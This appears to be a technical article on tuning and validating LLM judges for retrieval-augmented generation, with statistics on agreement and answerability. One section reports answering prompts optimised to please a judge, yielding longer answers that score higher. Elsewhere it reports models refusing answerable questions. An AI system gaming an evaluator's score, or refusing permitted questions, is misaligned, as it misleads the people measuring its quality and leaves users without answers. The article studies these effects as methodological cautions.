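COPRO uses a language model to write several new versions of the instructions, scores the judge's output under each one, and then has the model refine the best. It searches by coordinate ascent, improving one prompt at a time while holding any others fixed. For a judge with a single prompt, this means keeping a rewrite whenever the score goes up.

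MIPROv2 varies the instructions and the examples together. A language model drafts instructions based on the data, and the software assembles several sets of examples. Testing every combination would take too many model calls, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation. It tests some combinations, fits a statistical model that predicts how the others would score, and tries the most promising ones next.

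GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also uses written explanations of the judge's mistakes. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, used it on a judge that rates how badly speech-recognition errors distort what a patient said. Their loop ran as follows:

1. The judge labels a batch of three training items.
2. For each wrong label, the software writes feedback on what went wrong and how serious it was.
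3. A language model reads the prompt, the failures and the feedback, and drafts several improved prompts.
4. The software tests the drafts on a validation set. It keeps a varied group of strong prompts, including some that do best on particular items but not on average.
5. The loop repeats until the prompts stop improving.

In the bridge example, step 4 could save a prompt that catches wrong intervals but is too harsh elsewhere, and a later round could fix the harshness.

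| Optimiser | What it varies | What it maximises | Where human labels enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabeledFewShot | Examples | Nothing | In the prompt |
| COPRO | Instructions | A score on labelled items | In the score |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and examples | A score on labelled items | In the score and the prompt |
| GEPA | Instructions | A score on labelled items, with a varied group of prompts kept | In the score and the feedback |

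The team chooses the score that the optimiser maximises, and a poor choice can make the judge worse. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers on judges that check LinkedIn's recruiting software. The optimiser TextGrad maximised plain accuracy on a judge of job locations, where 78% of the items had the same label. Accuracy reached about 0.87 during the search, but the finished prompt had a kappa of −0.057, down from 0.035 at the start. Lu and colleagues explain that the accuracy target pushed the judge towards the common label.

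Ellis and colleagues gave GEPA a table of penalties for different mistakes. Calling a significant clinical error harmless scored −1.2, and confusing neighbouring grades carried a smaller penalty. A team that worries more about false passes than false fails can likewise penalise false passes more heavily.

Spearman correlation is an awkward optimisation target because it is computed over a whole set of scores. An optimiser that grades one item at a time needs a per-item measure instead, such as the distance between the judge's score and the human rating. Gao and colleagues don't say which function they maximised.

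### RAGalyst's results and their uncertainty

Gao and colleagues ran two prompt optimisers, COPRO and MIPROv2, on 500 training items for each metric and tested the resulting prompts on another 500. The training items came from STS-B for correctness and SQuAD 2.0 for answerability. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and also wrote the candidate prompts. MIPROv2 did best on correctness, so they added eight examples to its prompt with LabeledFewShot. Neither optimiser helped on answerability, so they added two examples to the handwritten prompt.

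The table gives the Spearman correlations with the human labels. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from Gao and colleagues' figures.

| Prompt | Correctness | Answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 0.874 (0.85 to 0.90) | 0.700 (0.65 to 0.75) |
| COPRO | 0.881 (0.86 to 0.90) | 0.670 (0.61 to 0.72) |
| MIPROv2 | 0.887 (0.86 to 0.91) | 0.669 (0.61 to 0.72) |
| MIPROv2 with eight examples | 0.894 (0.87 to 0.91) | – |
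| Handwritten with two examples | – | 0.632 (0.57 to 0.69) |

The paper itself reports standard errors, which are 0.053 for all four correctness prompts. They come from a formula by Bonett and Wright (2000), where ρ is the correlation and n the number of items:

standard error = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

With ρ = 0.894 and n = 500, the standard error is 0.053. As with the earlier 0.874, this error applies to the transformed correlation, z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)). On that scale, 0.894 becomes 1.44, with an interval from 1.34 to 1.55, which converts back to 0.87 to 0.91. Applying the error directly to 0.894 would give a far too wide interval of 0.79 to 1.00.

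The intervals for the handwritten prompt and the best optimised prompt overlap, but this doesn't show whether the gain is real. Comparing intervals treats the two results as if they came from separate samples, when both prompts scored the same 500 pairs. A sample with many difficult pairs would lower both correlations, and this effect largely cancels out in the difference between them.

A paired test examines the difference between the two prompts' correlations directly. In a paired bootstrap, the software draws 500 pairs from the test set, allowing repeats, and computes both correlations on that draw. It does this thousands of times. If the middle 95% of the differences lies above zero, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

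If the two prompts were scored on separate samples, the rise in correlation from 0.874 to 0.894 would be only 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence. If they were scored on the same items, the rise is significant at the 5% level when the sampling errors of the two correlations are correlated above about 0.61, which is plausible for two prompts run on the same model. COPRO's gain of 0.007 would need a correlation of about 0.96. Gao and colleagues report no paired test, which would take minutes to run with the scores.

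Answerability labels are yes or no, so McNemar's test can show whether the two prompts differ significantly. It uses only the questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. If the labels are evenly split, correlations of 0.700 and 0.632 correspond to about 75 and 92 errors out of 500. That difference of 17 errors is significant if the prompts disagree on no more than 75 questions.

Gao and colleagues tried several numbers of examples and describe no validation set for choosing among them. They also seem to have chosen MIPROv2 over COPRO because of its test score. The 0.894 is therefore the best of several attempts on the same 500 pairs, and is probably a little too high.

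They sensibly kept the handwritten prompt for answerability. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but two examples can't cover the many ways a passage can fail to answer a question, and a judge may overgeneralise from them. Adding rules to a clinical judge's prompt has also worsened agreement.

### Eight rockets or ten

The content of the winning correctness prompt matters more than the extra 0.02. Unlike the handwritten version, the optimised prompt describes only the two ends of the scale and asks the judge for a "similarity score". It also includes eight rated pairs from STS-B, mostly news headlines and image captions.

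In one pair, the answer reports eight rockets fired from Gaza, the reference reports ten, and the score is 0.7. That is reasonable as a measure of similarity, but it shows a judge grading answers about bridge manuals that an answer with the wrong number should get most of the marks.

A held-out set from the same source, such as more STS-B pairs, can show that a prompt overfits its training items, but not that the labels describe the wrong task, because its own labels describe that task too. An optimiser can therefore raise the correlation with STS-B while making the judge worse at checking inspection intervals. No engineer labelled answers for the comparison, so it is unknown whether that happened here.

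### Trials on the judge's own task

Other teams have tuned judges using labels for the task the judge would perform. None of the following trials tested a RAG system, but they show how well agreement persists on new items.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) tunes a judge for ChatInvent, AstraZeneca's chemistry assistant, which calls software tools to design molecules and plan their synthesis. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tunes a judge that rates how faithfully a sentence expresses a set of structured facts. The table lists both alongside the speech-recognition and recruiting judges.

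| Trial | Method | Labelled items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granqvist and colleagues | LabeledFewShot | 20 training, 10 test | Agreement score rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on the test items |
| Kochelka and colleagues | Repeated revision with DeepSeek as judge | 540 tuning, 108 held-out | DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on tuning items and 0.350 on held-out items; Kimi K3's was 0.71 on both |
| Ellis and colleagues | GEPA | 218 training, 30 validation, 50 test | Kappa of 0.816 on the test items |
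| Lu and colleagues, employment type | SPEAR | 94 training, 130 validation, later split in half | Kappa of 0.820 on one half and 0.377 on the other |

The drug discovery gain was measured on only 40 majority ratings, from five experts who rated the answers to ten test questions on four qualities. The agreement score gives half credit for a near miss, so the rise from 0.80 to 0.86, about 2.5 points out of 40, would require only five of the judge's ratings to gain half a point each. Granqvist and colleagues had also used all 30 questions, including the ten test questions, to pick Gemini 3.1 Pro from four candidate judges.

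The labels also limited what the trial could show. For relevance and structural clarity, the experts' majority vote contained no negative verdicts, so the trial can't show whether the examples helped the judge to catch those failures. The experts agreed with one another fairly well on completeness (Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.63), but kappa was only 0.12 to 0.27 on the other three qualities, so an optimiser would have little to learn from those labels.

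The faithfulness trial gives the clearest sign of overfitting. Kochelka and colleagues revised their prompt while running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, froze it, and only then labelled the 108 held-out items. DeepSeek's agreement dropped sharply on those items. Four other judge configurations used the same prompt, and their weighted kappas ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 on the tuning items and from 0.71 to 0.76 on the held-out ones, so the held-out items were not harder in general. Only DeepSeek, whose errors had guided the revisions, showed a large drop. Chance may explain part of it, since 108 items is a small sample.

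Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models write less faithfully when the facts they receive are false. Faithfulness scores fell by 0.177 points on a five-point scale with DeepSeek as the judge and by 0.049 with Kimi K3, so relying on DeepSeek would have changed the study's conclusion. The trial doesn't show how much the prompt revisions helped, because the comparison of judges uses only the final prompt.

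Ellis and colleagues have a better test set and a strong result, but with only 50 items, the 95% interval for kappa is still wide, from 0.65 to 0.93. Two clinicians labelled the items separately and then resolved their disagreements. The judge's kappa was 0.713 against one clinician's own labels and 0.497 against the other's, while the kappa between the two clinicians was 0.505. By that measure, the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

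It is hard to say how much of this is due to GEPA, because the main results compare the tuned judge with the clinicians and with other models running the same prompt, but not with the same judge using the untuned prompt. The other models scored lower, perhaps in part because GEPA had adapted the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SPEAR replaces a fixed search procedure with an agent that writes Python code to analyse the judge's errors, for example by counting which labels it confuses. On the employment-type judge, it averaged a kappa of 0.562 over seven runs, compared with 0.461 for GEPA. Both averages come from the 130 validation items that guided the search. When Lu and colleagues split these items in half and scored finished prompts on each half, SPEAR scored higher on the first (0.820 against 0.480) and GEPA scored higher on the second (0.691 against 0.377).

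Lu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to chance in a small sample, and with 65 items in each half, a few borderline cases can move kappa by 0.1 or more. The search may also have used the "held-out" half. They describe re-scoring final prompts, which the search could have chosen using all 130 items.

The cleaner test used Banking77, a public set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories, with about 231 held-out items. The starting prompt had a kappa of 0.791. SPEAR raised it to 0.927 and GEPA to 0.816, but MIPRO, restricted to changing the instructions, lowered it to 0.753. This is good evidence that an optimiser can find improvements that carry over to new items, although sorting questions by topic is simpler than deciding whether an answer is right.

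The benefit also varies with the judge model. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), GEPA changed the agreement scores of six small open-weight judges by at most 0.06 on a hate-speech task and on Scruples, a set of everyday moral dilemmas. Adding examples to the prompt raised all six scores on hate speech, by 0.08 to 0.16, but on Scruples it cut the score of Gemma 3 12B from 0.24 to 0.13. *SPLICE* (2026), which tuned judges towards human ratings of chatbot answers, found that validation correlations varied much more across six judge models with a best-of-N search (standard deviation 0.166) than with step-by-step searches (0.033 to 0.046).

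Reading the training errors can be as useful as the new prompt. In one run on the job-location judge, SPEAR's agent found that annotators had passed extractions with impossible commuting areas, such as "commutable distance to US/EMEA", against the written rule. In such a case, a domain expert has to decide whether to change the rule or the labels, because an optimiser left alone will fit the prompt to the labels even where they contradict the rule.

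### Tuning the answers to please the judge

The same kind of software can tune the prompt of the system that writes the answers, with the judge's score as the target. Unlike tuning the judge's prompt, this search doesn't use human labels. It raises the judge's scores, but whether people would also rate the answers higher depends on how good the judge is.

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for four answering models on LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exam questions that models answer without retrieval. A language model criticised answers that had scored below the original prompt's, rewrote the prompt, and kept the rewrite if the judge's average score rose. The search used 300 questions. On a test set of 2,541 others, scores rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100 when the same judge guided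 the search and marked the test.

Changing the judge had a similar effect. With the original prompt, answers scored 1.3 to 6.4 points higher under the lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, than under the strict one, DeepSeek-V3. A gain of that size is weak evidence of better legal quality unless lawyers confirm it.

Some prompts also overfitted to the strict judge's feedback. One included an instruction not to switch from a particular article of the criminal code to two others, which doesn't help with most exam questions. For three of the four answering models, the strict judge gave higher scores to prompts tuned with the lenient judge than to prompts tuned with its own feedback. For gpt-oss-20b, the gains were 7.2 points with the lenient judge's feedback and 3.4 points with the strict judge's.

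Success with a second judge shows that a prompt doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but two judges can share a preference, such as one for longer answers. Elganayni and colleagues read the ten answers whose scores had risen most and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer than before. Answers with the largest gains are the most likely to look improved, so it would be a much stronger check to have lawyers mark a random sample without knowing which prompt produced each answer.

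Tuning a RAG system's prompt against a judge can make the judge's earlier validation unreliable, because the team measured its agreement with experts on answers from the old prompt. Tuning favours answers that the judge scores highly, including any that it scores highly by mistake. For example, if the correctness judge gives 0.7 to a fluent answer with the wrong interval, the search will tend to favour that answer over an abstention that scores 0. The experts therefore need to label a new sample of answers after tuning and count the false passes again.

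## Judging whether the retrieved text can answer the question

Whether a model should abstain depends on whether the retrieved passages contain the answer, so scoring an abstention means judging the passages as well as the response. The models that write the answers are poor at judging the passages. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the 300 questions with insufficient documents, and some refused almost 30% of the 300 with sufficient documents. A separate answerability judge can catch some of these errors, but its verdicts depend on the definition of "enough to answer", which varies among researchers.

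### A plausible answer, even a false one

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if the information in them supports at least one plausible answer to the question. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the ten-year-old bridge manual is sufficient for the question about hanger cables.

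Joren and colleagues chose this definition partly because a live system has no reference answer to check against, and partly because benchmark reference answers are sometimes wrong.

For questions that take several steps, the reader may combine facts from the passages but may not supply a missing fact. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to establish where Bob was born. The passages become sufficient if they add that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

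Sufficiency is harder to judge when the question or the passages are ambiguous. Suppose the question is what sport Mia plays, and the passages mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this sufficient, because the passages give an answer for either Mia. But if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passages become sufficient if they add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, because no train runs from Texas to France. That inference requires some knowledge of geography, so the definition allows at least a little outside knowledge.

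In the bridge example, a page that requires inspection every 12 months for uncoated cables and every 24 months for coated ones resembles the Mia case, and a system can answer by giving both intervals. If the search returns pages from both editions of the manual and nothing shows which edition is in force, the passages contradict each other, and Joren and colleagues treat contradictory information as insufficient. Their definition fails to exclude an outdated page only when the search returns that page alone.

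### Three rules and one maintenance log

RAGalyst's answerability prompt is stricter, and a passage fails if the reader would have to infer anything beyond the text. The judge in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) sees the reference answer and decides whether the documents support the core of that answer, choosing "yes", "partial" or "no".

Suppose the current manual requires an inspection every 12 months and after any flood, and evaluators use that as the reference answer. The search misses the manual and returns a maintenance log, which records inspections in May of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The log is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because a reader can work out a 12-month interval from the dates. It is insufficient under RAGalyst's rule, because it doesn't include a required interval. It is partial under Kochergin and Konovalov's rule, because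 it supports the interval but contains nothing about floods.

| Retrieved page | A plausible answer exists | No inference beyond the text | Reference answer supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current edition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old edition, 24 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maintenance log | Yes | No | Partial |
| A page about repainting | No | No | No |

The reference-answer rule can be used only in tests. There, it is the only one of the three rules that rejects the old edition when no other edition is retrieved. It also rejects passages that support a different but valid answer, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the reference answers. The strict rule suits filtering test questions, where losing a few good items does little harm. It would make a live system abstain whenever an engineer could have inferred the answer from the page.

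A published accuracy figure for an answerability judge therefore applies only to the rule its annotators followed.

### The 115-item test and a newer model

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, without using reference answers. They made the set difficult by choosing passages that often mention the subject of the question without answering it. Their judge, which they call an autorater, lists the smaller questions a reader would have to settle, including any arithmetic. It then answers each one and gives a verdict of 0 or 1.

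Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024, matched 93% of the labels when the prompt included one worked example and 87% when it didn't. The published precision and recall imply that 62 of the contexts were sufficient and 53 were not, which gives the following errors:

| Method | Accuracy | Insufficient contexts accepted (of 53) | Sufficient contexts rejected (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
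| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge model | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE-NLI, a model that checks support for the reference answer | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Text search for the reference answer | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

FLAMe is slightly more accurate than zero-shot Gemini, but it accepts more of the insufficient contexts, which is the worse error if the judge is meant to stop unsupported answers. TRUE-NLI rejects 17 sufficient contexts, some of them probably because it applies a different definition of sufficiency. For example, a passage about another person with the same name can support a plausible answer without supporting the reference answer.

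With 115 items, the 95% interval for Gemini's 93% runs from about 87% to 96%. The benefit of the worked example is also uncertain. It cut errors from 15 to 8 on the same items, but that drop is significant at the 5% level only if the example made no more than one correct label wrong. The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone who copies it should check it.

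These models are now old. In 2026, Chen and colleagues ran the same autorater prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each of their test items has a sufficient and an insufficient version. In one of their illustrations, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. The sufficient version has one passage naming the director as Bong Joon-ho and another giving his date of birth. The insufficient version replaces the second passage with one about the film's awards.

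A judge earns one point for scoring the sufficient version higher and half a point for a tie. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784 over six datasets, ranging from 0.676 on invented news stories to 0.864 on recent Wikipedia text. For a judge that outputs only yes or no, this score equals balanced accuracy, except that items in many pairs count more. Gemini 1.5 Pro's balanced accuracy on the 115 items was 0.93.

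That doesn't mean the newer model is worse, because the test items and labels are both different. Joren and colleagues had people read each context, while Chen and colleagues took their labels from how each dataset was built and didn't have anyone recheck them. GPT-6 Luna gave both versions the same verdict in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and these ties account for at least 60% of the points it lost.

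RINSE, a scorer that Chen and colleagues built from three small models, averaged 0.837 and took about 37 milliseconds per question. Its scores are graded and so rarely tie, which may explain part of its lead. But on SQuAD 2.0, which includes deliberately misleading questions, GPT-6 Luna was clearly better (0.799 against 0.684).

The same work reports that counting how many of a question's words occur in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly on SQuAD 2.0, with a score of 0.993. The same count scored 0.573, little better than chance, when the unanswerable questions were ones that annotators had written about each passage. If a team fills its own test with off-topic questions, a judge that passes may only be matching words. A better test for the bridge manual would pair a question about how often to repaint the hanger cables with the page about inspecting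 them.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) compares a Llama model acting as judge with ten university students. The students read 700 sets of a question, an answer and a document, and decided whether the document contained the information needed to give that answer. The judge agreed with them on 82.8% of the sets. On the 200 sets that two students labelled independently, the students agreed with each other on 89.5%. The judge was therefore some way below the human level, even though the task required only good English and no specialist training.

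### Recognising an abstention

After labelling the passages, annotators still have to decide whether the system abstained. If it replies, "The page gives no interval, but cables like these usually need inspection every 24 months," one annotator might call that an abstention because the system acknowledges that the interval is missing, while another might call it an answer because an inspector could act on the 24-month figure.

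*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) uses two labels for responses to unanswerable requests. The first records whether the system answered, declined or asked for clarification, and the second records whether the response was acceptable. The criteria for an acceptable response depend on the kind of request. If a question is too vague, the system may refuse, ask for details or cover several readings. If a user asks a text-only system for a photo, the only acceptable response is to say that it can't provide one.

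In Peng and colleagues' study, three authors independently labelled 150 responses. Their agreement rate was 0.76 on what the system did and 0.83 on whether that was acceptable. The paper calls the first label objective and the second subjective, so it is surprising that agreement was higher on the second. However, the second label has two options and the first has three, so annotators would agree on the second more often by chance. These annotators had also helped to write the definitions. People given only the instructions, which are all an LLM judge receives, would probably agree less.

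Abstention scores should also be reported with accuracy on questions that the documents can answer, because a prompt can improve the first while lowering the second. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, a prompt that told GPT-4o to use only the retrieved text and reject everything else raised acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 49.0% to 82.4%, but lowered correct answers to answerable questions from 88.4% to 74.8%. On a harder dataset of multi-step questions, the same prompt improved the abstention score of one version of the system but reduced its correct answers from 52.2% to 18.0%.

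*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as an abstention judge to study whether access to search makes models less likely to abstain. Across nine models, the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% without search to 47.7% with it. The judge's prompt defines an abstention as a response that clearly expresses uncertainty or points out a problem with the question, so the hedged reply about the cables would probably qualify.

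To check the judge, one annotator labelled 100 responses to unanswerable questions, all written by GPT-4o-mini itself. The judge and the annotator agreed on 84% of them. If about half of the responses were abstentions, as in the main results for this model, kappa would be about 0.68. With only one annotator, there is no measure of human agreement to compare this with.

In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the annotator didn't. Xie and colleagues call this a conservative bias that doesn't systematically favour any model. "Lenient" would be a better word, because abstaining was the right response to every question in the sample and the judge credited ten responses that the annotator would not have. But a 10 to 6 split could easily arise by chance, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The annotator saw responses from only one model, so it is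 also unknown whether the bias favours some models.

The judge's errors matter for the main finding only if they differ between responses written with search and without it. The judge disagreed with the annotator on 16% of items, and the drop is only 7 percentage points, so even a modest difference could change the size of the drop. Labelling a hundred responses of each kind would have tested this. Xie and colleagues also compared three LLM judges, which agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention verdicts, more often than the default judge agreed with the annotator.

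### When the listed document is missing

Labelling the passages for every question and every version of a search system takes a lot of work. Many benchmarks already list the relevant documents for each question, called gold documents. A shortcut is to treat a question as unanswerable if the search returned no gold document, and to count an abstention as correct.

Kochergin and Konovalov tested this on 858 conversational questions from RECOR, a benchmark built mainly from online question-and-answer forums. They ran four search setups of increasing quality and had Microsoft's open model phi-4 judge whether each set of five retrieved documents supported the reference answer. The table gives ranking quality as nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when gold documents rank nearer the top.

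| Search setup | Ranking quality | Sets with no gold document | Of these, sets that contain the answer anyway | Precision of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the latest question | 0.18 | 72% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Keywords from the whole conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Keywords from questions expanded by a language model | 0.55 | 23% | 68% | 0.18 |
| Expanded questions plus embedding search | 0.59 | 18% | 72% | 0.10 |

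Precision here is the share of "unanswerable" labels that the judge confirms, excluding partial cases. The weakest search returned 614 sets with no gold document. The judge rated 375 of them insufficient and 173 sufficient, which gives a precision of 375 / (375 + 173) = 0.68. The best search returned about 158 such sets, and the judge rated about a dozen insufficient.

Much of the fall occurs because a better search leaves few questions without an answer, so even a small number of wrong labels outnumbers the right ones. But the shortcut also became worse at telling insufficient sets from sufficient ones. The share of insufficient sets it caught, minus the share of sufficient sets it wrongly flagged, fell from 0.52 to 0.15.

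One question in the benchmark asks why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. The search returned a document that answers it, explaining that the meters use glucose oxidase, an enzyme that reacts very specifically with D-glucose. The benchmark lists this document as irrelevant, even though the gold document, which the search didn't return, contains the same passage word for word. Under the shortcut, a system is therefore marked wrong if it answers correctly instead of abstaining.

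In organisations' own collections, the same text will often appear in more than one chunk. RAGalyst's chunks, for example, overlap by half, so most sentences occur in two of them. If a test set lists only one of the two as the right source, a search that finds the other will be counted as a failure.

The shortcut also changed which systems looked good. Under the shortcut, with the best search, three answering models scored 0.50 to 0.54 at telling sufficient documents from insufficient ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the judge's labels, one of them, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.72. Under the shortcut, the best detector of insufficient documents was the search engine's own confidence score, which doesn't involve reading the documents. Of 258 comparisons that such a study might report, 75 changed direction or statistical significance when the judge's labels replaced the shortcut, and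 25 did when another judge replaced phi-4.

These results depend on the judge, which might be too ready to accept documents on the right topic. Kochergin and Konovalov therefore had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 250 sets without showing it the search setup or the gold labels. Two runs of the audit agreed on 97% of the sets, which measures only the model's consistency with itself, and a third run settled the differences. The audit also found a decline in precision, from 0.70 to 0.21, though its lowest figure was about twice the judge's. The audit's kappa with phi-4 was only 0.38 across the three labels, and 0.59 when the partial cases were left out.

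The human evidence comes from another benchmark, MTRAG, whose annotators talked to a live RAG system and marked which of the passages they saw were relevant. Given one passage at a time, phi-4 classified 59% of the relevant passages as containing the answer, compared with only 8% of the passages the annotators had rejected. This is good evidence that phi-4 does not simply accept any passage on the right topic. On MTRAG, the precision of the shortcut fell from 0.72 with the weakest search to 0.50 with the best.

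Those precision figures still come from phi-4. With the best search on MTRAG, it judged that 109 sets with no gold document contained the answer. Just one of these verdicts relied only on passages that annotators had rejected, but 56 relied only on passages that no annotator had seen for that question. Nobody has confirmed that those passages contain the answers.

In a test on real search results, Chen and colleagues labelled a set of passages insufficient if it lacked any of the annotated supporting passages. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.800 on this test, but some of its apparent errors may come from sets where it found the answer in other passages.

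A team can run one of Kochergin and Konovalov's checks in an afternoon without any human labels. They gave each judge documents retrieved for a different conversation, which should almost never contain the answer. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 sets and phi-4 accepted 4.1%, but SmolLM3-3B, a small model, accepted 30.7%. A judge that fails this check is too lenient to use. Passing it doesn't show that the judge can handle documents about the right subject, so an engineer should also read a few dozen of the sets that lack the listed page. These should come from the team's best search, where the shortcut is most often wrong.

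## Comparing judges with annotators on a large scale: NVIDIA and TREC

Most of the human checks on answerability judges covered at most a few hundred items. Two projects compared judges of correctness and faithfulness with people on a much larger scale. Han and colleagues at NVIDIA tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers for *Judge's Verdict*, published in October 2025. At the TREC search evaluations, people and a judge both labelled almost 11,000 pairs, each consisting of an answer sentence and its source.

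### Two passes and two thresholds

The NVIDIA answers came from six datasets of similar size, covering encyclopedia articles, conversations, technical support, PDFs and corporate documents. Four language models wrote the answers, some with retrieved passages, some with the correct passages and some with none. Three annotators compared each answer with its reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators had degrees and relevant experience, and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before starting the main work.

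The judges used Answer Accuracy, the two-pass correctness measure from Ragas. A rating of 0 means no alignment with the reference, 2 means partial alignment and 4 means exact alignment. The second pass swaps the answer and the reference, which tends to cancel any preference for the text in one position.

Suppose the reference requires a bridge inspection every 12 months and after any flood, and the system answers "every 12 months". The judge might give 2 on the first pass because the answer omits the inspection after a flood. The second pass swaps the two texts, and the judge might give 4 because the reference covers everything in the system's answer. The final score would be (2/4 + 4/4) / 2 = 0.75.

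The annotators couldn't give 0.75, and Han and colleagues don't explain how they compared such in-between scores with the annotators' three grades. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the difference in scales.

A judge first had to reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average scores, and 36 of the 54 did. Han and colleagues then compared each judge's average kappa with the annotators' own average of 0.801. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed this second test.

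The second test is meant to catch judges like the hypothetical harsh one, which had a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. None of the 36 judges fit that pattern, and the lowest kappa among them was 0.709. The 27 that passed both tests are also the 27 with the highest correlations, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same judges without kappa. Constant harshness is still worth checking for with other prompts and scales.

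| Judge | Correlation | Average kappa | z-score | Han and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| Bagel 34B | 0.872 | 0.804 | 1.01 | Super-consistent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.61 | Human-like |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.831 | 0.753 | −0.96 | Human-like |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.804 | 0.709 | −2.16 | Failed |

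GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers in RAGalyst, barely passed the correlation test and clearly failed the second. RAGalyst used a different prompt, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it's a reason to check GPT-4o-mini against human annotations before relying on its scores.

### What "human-like" measures

The labels in the table depend on a z-score:

z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between annotators) / standard deviation of the kappas between annotators

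Han and colleagues call a judge human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and super-consistent if z is above 1. They describe this as a Turing test for judges because a human-like judge would be hard to pick out from a group of annotators.

Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. The pairs aren't independent, since any two share an annotator, but even if they were, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 7.7 times the estimate. A cut-off at one standard deviation is therefore close to arbitrary. If Han and colleagues had set it at 1.5, they would have found no super-consistent judges.

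The published z-scores also don't follow from the formula. A judge with a kappa below 0.801 should have a negative z-score, yet Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798 and a z-score of +0.61. Han and colleagues say the human average depends on which judge is in the group. But including a judge's lower kappa in the human average could not bring that average below the judge's kappa. The text also gives a kappa range of 0.781 to 0.816 for judges that pass as human-like, while the table includes such judges with kappas as low as 0.753.

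The difference between the two labels is small. The four super-consistent judges have kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, at most 0.012 above the annotators' average. The sampling error of a single kappa near 0.80 on 1,994 items is also about 0.012. GPT-4.5 has a higher kappa than Bagel 34B, but only Bagel counts as super-consistent.

Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or miss nuances that people notice. High agreement needn't be suspicious. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 10% of answers as right or wrong, independently of one another. Any two of them then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. A judge that never makes a mistake agrees with each of them on 90% and so looks super-consistent, while one that makes as many mistakes as they do agrees on 82% and looks human-like.

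A team that wants correct verdicts should prefer the first judge. However, a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes would also agree with them unusually often, and the team can't tell from agreement figures whether a judge is accurate or shares those mistakes. It could find out by having someone other than the annotators check a sample of disputed answers against the source documents.

### The alternative annotator test

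A more direct approach is to ask whether the judge could take one annotator's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for this that needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator, say engineer A.
2. On each item, measure how well A's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the judge's label does.
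3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than A's share minus a margin, called epsilon. The margin reflects the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
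5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

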